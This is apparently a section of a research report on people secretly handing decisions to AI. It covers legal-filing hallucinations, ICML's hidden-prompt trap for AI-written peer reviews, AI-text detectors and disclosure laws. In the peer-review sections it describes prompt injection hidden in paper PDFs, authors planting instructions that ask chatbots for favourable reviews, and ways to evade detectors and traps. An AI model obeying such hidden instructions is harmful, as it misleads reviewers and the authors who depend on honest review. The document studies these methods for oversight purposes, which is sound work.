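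Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Charlotin thinks the number is small, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts an earlier count at about one documented case per 41,000 American lawsuits. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how many lawyers file AI work without reading it.

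### Better models leave fewer clues

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

Under the earlier formula for detectability, a tenfold drop in AI's error rate can make this signal about a hundred times less informative. Suppose that 0.01% of carefully checked filings contain a non-existent case, compared with 2% of filings that a lawyer left to AI. The detectability of delegation is then about 4. If better models cut the 2% to 0.2%, detectability drops to about 0.04.

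Other mistakes remain, but they are harder to attribute to AI. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), an American appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The corrected version no longer had quotation marks around the invented quotations, but it still misdescribed the cases.

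Software can find a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes needlessly concede a point or drop a good argument, and that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would notice. Human lawyers make these mistakes too. If 5% of careful filings misdescribe a case and 6% of delegated ones do, detectability is only about 0.002.

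Insurance offers even less to check, because a denial letter as vague as Van Terheyden's contains no citation for the patient to look up.

### When admitting it costs less

The penalty for disclosing AI use varies. In their last experiment, Reif and colleagues asked 1,006 people to assess candidates for different tasks. For a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited than others. Atlassian found almost no laziness penalty among workers whose teams celebrated AI use. But these workers described their own teams, so the difference may come from the kinds of jobs they do. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that some disclosures of AI use did not reduce trust.

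Time may help as well. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard, knowing who uses it tells people less about a colleague.

An employer could speed this up by permitting some uses. An insurer might let its doctors use an approved tool to summarise files and draft letters, but require them to make the decision themselves. Some conferences now similarly let their reviewers use AI in a permitted way. Doctors could then mention the tool without admitting wrongdoing, and the insurer would have a record of its use.

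An amnesty would go further by lifting the employer's penalty for doctors who admit delegating decisions. In the notation above, it lowers s and leaves x high, so admission becomes more attractive to anyone who fears exposure. But an employer cannot stop colleagues and patients from distrusting these doctors, or stop the doctors from fearing replacement. Anonymous reports would avoid both problems because they would not identify the doctors who delegate, and they could still show the insurer whether its ban was working.

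Greater acceptance may also weaken the norm itself. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. Participants felt more regret if they had consulted an AI tool instead of a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller if people at the firm normally used AI. If anticipated regret discourages some people from delegating, making AI use normal would weaken that deterrent while making the use easier to admit.

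When people have a permitted way to use AI, they are therefore likely to disclose help with drafting before they disclose handing over a decision. A doctor who signs whatever the approved tool recommends could truthfully report using it without mentioning that she never opened the patient's file.

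## Can bans on AI in peer review and coursework be enforced?

Academic conferences have tried both banning AI and listing permitted uses. Before a conference accepts a paper, several researchers review it and recommend for or against. Many of them must review other people's papers in exchange for submitting their own. A chatbot can produce a plausible review in about a minute, and the authors who receive it usually don't learn who wrote it or how it was written.

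The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI research, received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. It assigned each main-track reviewer one of two rules. The no-AI rule prohibited any use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The limited-AI rule allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs", including asking them for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

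*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a small survey of past reviewers in which about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use it. Authors could insist on the no-AI rule for their paper if they were willing to review under it themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the organisers' later account, adds that nobody who strongly preferred the rule allowing limited AI use had to follow the ban. The reviewers whom ICML caught breaking the ban had therefore agreed to it.

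### A trap in the PDF

ICML's organisers hid text in the PDFs that reviewers download, instructing chatbots to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Software then searched each review for its paper's pair, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Software that judges writing style can wrongly flag the same person repeatedly, because someone who naturally writes like a chatbot does so in every review. The hidden phrases don't depend on writing style, so such a person is hardly more likely than anyone else to use the right pair by accident.

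The 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion pairs. Suppose a review written without AI contains eight phrases from the list. Those eight make 28 pairs, so the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is about 2 in a billion. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of wrongly flagging even one is about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues report the same figure for ICML's real test.

The test was less good at catching chatbot-written reviews. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, it worked more than 80% of the time for most leading models, but some models did not follow the instruction. Rao and colleagues had reached 98.6% with older models by asking for an invented citation at the start of the review. The mark survived paraphrasing by another chatbot in more than 94% of cases.

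### How many reviewers got away with it

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML rejected the 497 papers submitted by the 398 people who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered; the other 108 had no such paper to reject. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all the reviews those people had written.

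The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 reviews under the no-AI rule, so the share caught was 1.5%. The share of reviewers caught was higher, at roughly one in 22 of the about 11,000 who worked under the ban.

Kim and colleagues, who worked with the organisers, also surveyed reviewers anonymously and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text:

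| Measure | No-AI rule | Limited-AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use their rule banned | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The last row covers 1,000 reviews by people whom the organisers had assigned to one rule or the other at random.

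The hidden phrases end up in a review only if the reviewer gives the PDF to a chatbot and copies enough of its answer. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a proof, or put its criticisms into her own words, would not be caught. Agarwal and colleagues say that the test may catch only the most careless offenders. The count is therefore a lower bound on breaches of the ban.

The survey, which excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, gives a rough estimate of the detection probability q. If 22.5% of the remaining 10,500 or so reviewers used AI, about 2,400 went undetected, and the test caught around one offender in six. The real share caught may be lower. Only 732 reviewers under the ban answered, winners of the top reviewing award were over-represented, and some offenders may not admit to using AI even anonymously.

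Pangram's results suggest far more AI use than reviewers admitted. Some of the gap may come from honest reviewers who now write more like chatbots, a change that Rao and colleagues warned about. Pangram's good record on human reviews comes mostly from texts written before chatbots were common.

A one-in-six chance of losing a paper is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because ICML accepted only 26.6% of its papers and most of those rejected as a penalty would probably have failed anyway. Embarrassment aside, the threat lowered an offender's chance of having a paper accepted by less than five percentage points on average, while using AI saved time on several reviews.

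Even so, the ban changed reviewers' behavior. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a rule, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the no-AI rule and 35% under the limited-AI rule. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Even when few offenders are caught, a ban can restrain people who want to follow it or who overestimate their chance of getting caught.

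Authors could hardly have told from the results which rule their reviewers followed. ICML's organisers switched 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the limited-AI rule to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these papers, with an average score of 3.31 out of 6, and 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the limited-AI rule, with an average of 3.32. Reviews were slightly longer where AI was allowed. This is rare experimental support for the earlier point about insurers' letters, that people may learn very little from outcomes about who made the decision. It doesn't prove that AI leaves a reviewer's judgement unchanged, because many people used AI under both rules, and harsher and kinder verdicts could cancel out.

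### Objections to the trap

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on".

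Auer also described a more practical problem with the hidden text, which became visible when he converted papers to Word, as he sometimes does. He assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected the first paper, then withdrew his complaint when he found the same text in a second. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions asking chatbots for a favourable review. Under its policy, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats this as attempted collusion. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but it could not give this advice to reviewers who marked a paper down without saying why.

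Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. She called the method a "poor mechanism" and thought it put too much blame on reviewers for the wider problems of peer review. If NeurIPS reused the same phrases in many papers, ICML's guarantee against false alarms would not apply there. One phrase The Transmitter quotes, "The claims of the paper", is something any reviewer might write.

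Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, replied that hidden prompts are feasible and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for them. He said people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI reviews. In their own account, the organisers said they were judging only the breach of a rule that reviewers had accepted, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

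Auer's worry about trust has some merit, but authors also have to trust that reviewers read their papers, and the trap protects that trust. The penalty is harder to defend, because rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may not know how their colleague wrote a review. The penalty might encourage members of small teams to check on each other, but they would have to ask about reviews that are normally confidential.

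### What happened when ICLR asked for disclosure

In 2026, ICLR instead let reviewers and authors use AI, provided they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned that reviewers who used a chatbot to write a review from scratch could break its ethics code, for instance by exposing a confidential paper, and could have their own submissions rejected.

Because ICLR publishes its reviews, outsiders could test them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and contributed to more than half. Pangram sells the detector it used, but the same check found no fully AI-written reviews from 2022. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) likewise found almost none at ICLR in 2022 and 2023 and far more later. Reviews at *Nature Communications* showed a similar rise somewhat later.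 AI-written reviews have clearly become much more common, though 21% is probably too high for reviews that AI wrote without human input.

AI detectors assess who wrote the sentences, which is a poor guide to whether the judgement was delegated to AI. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews written by 2017 and used AI to produce tens of thousands of others with varying amounts of human input. In some, a chatbot expanded a human reviewer's main points into a full review. The detector Pangram classed more than 90% of these as fully AI-generated, although a person had made the judgements. But if a reviewer asks a chatbot for its verdict and writes it up herself, her review will look human-written.

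ICLR knew its detectors were imperfect. It ran two of them on over 75,000 reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, only about reviews that both classed as entirely AI-written. According to ICLR (2026), the area chairs treated this as one sign of poor quality, and people repeatedly flagged for bad reviews would lose their place as reviewers. The rule was about disclosure, but its enforcement depended largely on the quality of the review.

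Authors who cited nonexistent publications were easier to catch. Software compared references with databases and the web, but it made many mistakes, such as flagging a real paper whose title had been translated into English. At least three people therefore checked each paper with flagged references before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. Like the invented cases in lawyers' filings, nonexistent references were strong evidence, but they could expose only authors who had left them in.

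*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found a statement disclosing AI use in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR. Journal articles from early 2025 were far less open, according to research cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). Those that statistical tests linked to AI outnumbered those that admitted using it by roughly 40 to one. ICLR's disclosure requirement may have made authors much more open, though the two figures don't measure the same thing.

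But 95 of the ICLR papers contained an identical statement. It listed every detail researchers say they expect, yet 95 unrelated projects are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way. From 2027, ICLR will require a disclosure section in every paper. That should produce more statements, but authors may also copy more of them.

### Why the more sensible rule is harder to enforce

Many conferences and journals let reviewers use AI to polish their writing but not to form their opinions. Correcting a reviewer's grammar does not take a decision away from her, so this rule fits the purpose of a restraint norm better than a total ban does, but it is also harder to enforce.

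Saha and colleagues tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero on peer reviews. Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the reviews written entirely by people, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 1%. However, when people had used a chatbot only to polish the language of their reviews, Pangram labelled 3.1% of them as AI-written and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. If every review at a conference with 75,000 reviews had been polished this way, either detector could wrongly flag more than 2,000 of them.

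Under a total ban these flags would be correct, because polishing would be a breach. Pangram would miss about three quarters of the polished reviews, which it classified as entirely human-written. GPTZero would miss only about a tenth, but it also flagged some reviews written without AI. A total ban is still easier to enforce against wholesale copying, but it also forbids harmless help. A ban on all armed drones would involve a similar trade-off.

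Reviewers can also try to disguise AI text with "humanizer" software, which rewrites it to look less like a chatbot's work. In the same tests, Pangram labelled every review in one AI-written set as AI-generated before this rewriting, but only 44.6% afterwards. It labelled another 48.2% "mixed", which would be enough for an accusation under a total ban but not under a rule that allows polishing. GPTZero wrongly labelled 65.6% of polished human reviews as AI-written after they had gone through the humanizer. An honest reviewer who used a humanizer to avoid a false accusation could therefore make that accusation more likely.

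ICML's limited-AI rule was hard to enforce. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 24.2% of reviewers under that rule had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had asked it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One reviewer said that AI had sometimes influenced the final judgement. The hidden phrases flagged 2.9% of reviews under this rule, but the organisers took no action because the rule allowed reviewers to give the paper to a chatbot. A match proved a breach where AI was banned, but under the limited rule it could not show whether a reviewer had asked for help with wording or for an opinion.

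People also had trouble telling what was allowed. Many who admitted questionable uses blamed their workload or uncertainty about the rules. ICML's instructions barred area chairs from using generative AI in any form, but Kim and colleagues report that area chairs received no specific guidance, so they may not have known about the ban. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 46.9% had used generative AI.

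Detectors are more reliable on long texts, because they can test many passages. In 2026, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions to its track for opinion papers, partly because Pangram attributed large shares of their text to AI. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% error rate per passage would rarely produce mistakes in half the passages of one paper. But this assumes the errors are independent, and someone whose style resembles a chatbot's may trigger the same error throughout.

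### Students and the problem of base rates

Coursework poses the same problem on a larger scale. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them, and on average the AI's answers got better marks than the students'. Because the researchers knew which answers were AI-written, they could measure q for hidden AI use directly, at about 6%, which few studies have done.

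The experiment used AI models from 2023, and the markers were not looking for these particular scripts. Detectors have improved since then, as the results on peer reviews show, but so have the models. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, by Freeman for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they had used AI for assessed work, but only 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into it. A university that treated every trace of AI as cheating would therefore accuse many students who had used it only to explain a concept or suggest a structure.

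Suppose a university receives 100,000 essays a year, and AI wrote 5% of them from start to finish. The other students wrote their own essays and used AI only to polish the language, which the rules allow. Borrowing rounded figures from the tests on peer reviews, let the detector catch 98% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flag 3% of the polished ones:

| | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 5,000 | 4,900 |
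| Written by students, polished by AI | 95,000 | 2,850 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,750 |

The detector wrongly flags only 3% of honest essays, but more than a third of the accusations would be false because honest essays outnumber dishonest ones by 19 to one. If each student handed in eight essays a year and the errors were independent, an honest student would have a 22% chance of at least one false accusation. In practice, the same students would probably be flagged repeatedly because of how they write.

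The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detector's ability to catch cheats. Pangram reports a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 for human writing. At that rate, if no honest student used AI, the university would wrongly flag about ten essays instead of 2,850. But students would have to give up all AI help with their writing, and an accused student would still have no easy way to prove she had done so. Wrongly punishing people who kept a rule can also make them less willing to keep it, as happened in the experiments with noisy records.

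A flag can still be a useful reason to look further. In the example, a flagged essay has a 63% chance of being AI-written, up from 5% before it was flagged. A teacher could ask the student about it, much as ICLR's area chairs read a flagged review before acting.

### Testing the person instead of the text

A supervised exam avoids most of these problems. An invigilator can watch students write and keep phones out of the room, so nobody has to guess from the finished answer how the student produced it. But a three-hour exam cannot test everything, such as the ability to carry out six weeks of research, and it would be impractical for a conference to supervise 17,886 reviewers in person.

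Oral examinations let students do long projects at home and then answer questions about them. With two examiners and 15 minutes per student, a course of 300 students needs 150 hours of staff time. Universities could examine only a random share of students, which would deter cheating if a failed examination had serious consequences. But nervous students may do badly even if they did all the work, and a student who has carefully studied an AI-written essay may do well.

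The second problem depends on what the rule is for. Coursework is meant to make students learn, so a student who can explain and defend an essay has met much of that aim, whoever drafted the essay. A similar test falls short when the rule is meant to ensure that a person decides. A reviewer could show under questioning that she had read a paper, but she might still have taken her recommendation from a chatbot.

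The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has adopted this approach for papers. Its 2027 programme committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI, and requires each submission to come with a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them, and its rules address this without anyone having to establish who wrote the text. Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names, so a bad paper can hurt an author's reputation even if the conference rejects it.

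A recorded video is a weaker test than an oral examination because nobody can interrupt with a question, and an author could read out a script that AI wrote. Making a video still takes the author time, and watching one takes a reviewer much less effort than arranging an interview. The rules for STOC 2027 are experimental, so it is too early to say how well the videos distinguish authors who understand their papers from those who have only rehearsed them.

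Conferences could also provide the AI themselves. In a 2026 NeurIPS trial, reviewers worked either without AI or with one of two versions of a tool built into the reviewing website. Such a tool could record what reviewers asked, so the conference could see whether someone had requested a complete verdict. But as Kim and colleagues note, supplying a tool does not stop reviewers from using another chatbot. Reviewers who wanted to hide such a request would use one.

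### How long can a trap last?

Many respondents to ICML's survey thought any rule on AI would be extremely hard to enforce. Some wanted a total ban anyway, because they expected people to go beyond whatever use was allowed. Others said unenforceable limits punish only honest people, and that conferences should judge the reviews instead.

ICML showed that a conference can enforce a ban against the crudest breach, uploading a paper to an AI and pasting in its answer, with almost no risk of accusing the innocent. Once the organisers had built the system, software did the searching, and people had to check only the matches. Most of the disruption came afterwards, when area chairs had to replace deleted reviews and co-authors had their papers rejected.

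A rule against asking AI for an opinion and then rewriting it can't be reliably enforced by any method that examines only the finished review, however much a conference spends. A total ban on AI also forbids using it to polish prose, but detectors can enforce this only partly. Pangram misses most polished text, and GPTZero catches most of it but sometimes flags text written without AI. If a rule allows polishing, people who delegate their judgement to AI can claim that their prose sounds AI-written only because they polished it.

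Even the hidden phrases may not work for long. Some survey respondents praised them but called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. A reviewer can delete the hidden text or paste in only the visible part of the paper, and a chatbot that warns its user about suspicious instructions would reveal the hidden text. Organisers can respond with new phrases and hiding places, such as fonts that show one sentence to a person and another to a machine. But they would have to test these against every new generation of models, and each time they caught someone, other reviewers would learn what to look for.

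According to Agarwal and colleagues, the method caught 506 people in 2026 even though it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Some reviewers were evidently too busy or careless to take a simple precaution. But news of 497 rejected papers is harder to miss than a technical paper about hidden instructions. If the same test catches only 100 people next year, the organisers will not be able to tell from that number whether reviewers stopped using AI or learned to remove the hidden text.

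## Do registers and disclosure laws reveal who lets machines decide?

ICML could set a trap because it supplied the papers its reviewers read. Governments don't control the files that employers and insurers feed into their software, so many of them have ordered organisations to disclose what they use.

Disclosure laws may require an organisation to notify the person it is deciding about, publish an entry that anyone can read, or report to a regulator. A notice can show a rejected applicant that software played a part in her case. A public entry describes a system in general, which helps journalists and lawyers compare organisations but reveals little about why a particular applicant was rejected. A report to a regulator can include trade secrets, so it can describe the system's role in more detail, but the detail is useful only if the regulator reads it. All three can reveal that a system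 exists, and better disclosures also reveal what part it plays, but none shows whether the person who signed the decision thought about it.

### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, imposes the first two duties. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The employer does not have to send anything to the city.

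The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as the employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. This definition is close to this report's idea of delegation, which makes the law unusually relevant here and also explains much of the difficulty with it.

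An employer might rank applicants by a software score, a written test and a reference. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but apparently not if each counts for a third, because then no criterion outweighs the rest. Outsiders can't see the weights, and a recruiter who reads the score first may not know how much it sways her. Before the law took effect, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use such tools without an audit if they stayed outside the three situations. The city had narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting, according to SHRM, the human resources association.

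In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students looking for an audit clicked through 19 pages on average, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were. Some of the supposed notices were statements that the employer did not use such tools.

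The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. But a larger search found a similar pattern. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, whereas an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies are evading it.

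### Why silence could not count as a breach

An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided the law didn't apply. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit where nobody would look. It might have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't work out how many don't because nobody outside the companies knows how many the law covers.

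When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. So the law changed at least one employer's behaviour, but that employer's website would have looked the same as the website of an employer evading the law.

Under a disclosure law, a missing audit is strong evidence that an employer doesn't use a covered tool only if most employers that use one comply. As a rough calculation, suppose half of all employers use a covered tool and one in ten of those posts an audit. About 5% of all employers would post one, as in the Cornell study. Finding no audit on an employer's website would lower the chance that it uses a covered tool from 50% to 47%. If 95% of the employers using covered tools posted audits, finding none would lower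 the chance to about 5%.

The law also gives some employers a reason to withhold their audits. American regulators often treat it as a warning sign if a hiring process selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men advance but only 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7. Local Law 144 does not forbid this, but a rejected woman's lawyer could use the published figure in a discrimination case. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The published audits therefore probably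 overrepresent employers with good results.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose posting an audit would cost an employer $50,000 a year in fees and legal risk. Even if the employer faced the maximum fine for a full year, posting the audit would save it money on average only if its chance of having to pay the fine were above about 9%.

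The real chance seems to have been much lower. The city waited for complaints, but job seekers who have received no notice seldom have anything to complain about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

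The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so neither review could have caught a company that had published nothing. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had looked only at employers that had published audits. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to search for breaches beyond the complaints it receives. Wright and colleagues had thought that the department lacked the power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

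The same department has a more inventive approach to enforcing the law on paid sick leave. According to the NYC Mayor's Office, it plans to compare employers' sick leave records with national health statistics. People fall ill everywhere, so a company whose staff hardly ever take sick leave is probably preventing them from taking it. The department can't yet do the same for hiring software, because nobody knows what share of employers would be expected to give a score the most weight.

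### Europe's right to ask

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them, and requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". But if an employee signs each decision, the organisation can say that the decisions aren't "solely" automated and these rules don't apply. This gives organisations a reason to collect the kind of signature that Cigna's doctors provided.

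The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, scored how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA would not tell her which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, and argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it had not calculated it.

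After this ruling, a person's signature at the lender no longer settles whether the decision was automated. But someone still has to show that the lender draws strongly on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An internal target could be equally good evidence if it came to light, such as the one UnitedHealth reportedly set to stay within 1% of a program's forecast. A high rate of agreement with the program is weaker evidence when a person could plausibly have reached the same answers unaided.

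A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the organisation must explain. An Austrian phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation must allow her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not hand over the algorithm, and that a court can examine trade secrets behind closed doors. Such an examination helps catch false answers because it lets a judge compare the explanation with the system.

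Both rights work best for people who already suspect that software was involved in a decision. A patient like Van Terheyden, whose letter carried a doctor's signature, would have had to guess this before he thought of asking. GDPR requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions without being asked, but an organisation that counts the signature as human involvement will not think it has any to disclose.

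### What is left of the AI Act's register

Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act of 2024, an organisation that uses a listed "high-risk" system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. This duty is not limited to decisions made "solely" by machines. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance pricing. It does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims, so the software in our running example might not be covered.

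The Act also sets up a public EU database. Developers must register each high-risk system there, and public authorities must register the ones they use. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register it, so a job seeker will be able to look up a hiring program and read what it is for, but the database won't show her which employers bought it. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public can't see.

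As in New York, there is a loophole. A developer may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a file for a human to assess. But the developer has to register that claim, which is a better design than New York's because the exemption leaves a public record. National authorities can use the database to choose which claims to check, and can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

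In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the registration, calling it "crucial" for public accountability, but removes two items from the form: a short summary of why the developer considers the system low-risk, and the list of countries where it is available. The developer must still state the system's purpose and which exemption it relies on, and keep its full reasoning on file for authorities that ask. But journalists and job seekers lose access to the summary, which would have been the easiest part to dispute.

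The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, and it changed the dates more than the content:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, including notices to people | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

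Registration depends on the postponed rules about what counts as high-risk, so in practice it should begin when they take effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. A private employer could keep using a hiring program from 2026 without ever sending the Act's notice, as long as the program's design stayed much the same. Most software changes too often for this exemption to last, though developers and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant.

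GDPR's rights still apply in the meantime. A separate omnibus proposal would amend them too, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it was still in the legislative process.

### Governments that list their own software

Public registers have a longer record than the EU's database, and outsiders have checked several of them. The four national schemes below differ in scope, so their counts don't show which government uses the most AI.

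| Country | Published entries | What an outside check found | Penalty for an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 33 records by January 2025 | No ministry had added a record in the nine months after the government said it would be compulsory | None in law |
| Netherlands | Hundreds of algorithms | About 5% of 433 AI systems in central government were in the register | None |
| Canada | Fewer than 30 impact assessments by early 2024 | Researchers found 303 automated tools in use or tried out | Internal measures only |
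| United States | About 1,200 AI uses in 2023 | 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate lists | None |

The British figures come from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and from the Guardian, the Dutch ones from the national Court of Audit in 2024, and the American ones from the Government Accountability Office. The Canadian count of 303 comes from academics who built their own register from news reports, official documents and records requests. Not every tool they found needed an impact assessment, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. In late 2025 Canada's government published a wider register of more than 400 systems.

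The Dutch figure is the most useful because the auditors had a total to compare the register against, which nobody has for New York's employers. They asked 70 government bodies which AI systems they had, then looked for those systems in the register. About 19 in 20 were missing, even after the childcare benefit scandal and with a register built for the purpose. The share missing may have been higher, since the auditors depended on what the agencies told them. Because the agencies had told the auditors about these systems, many of the omissions probably came from neglect or low priority rather than a wish to hide them.

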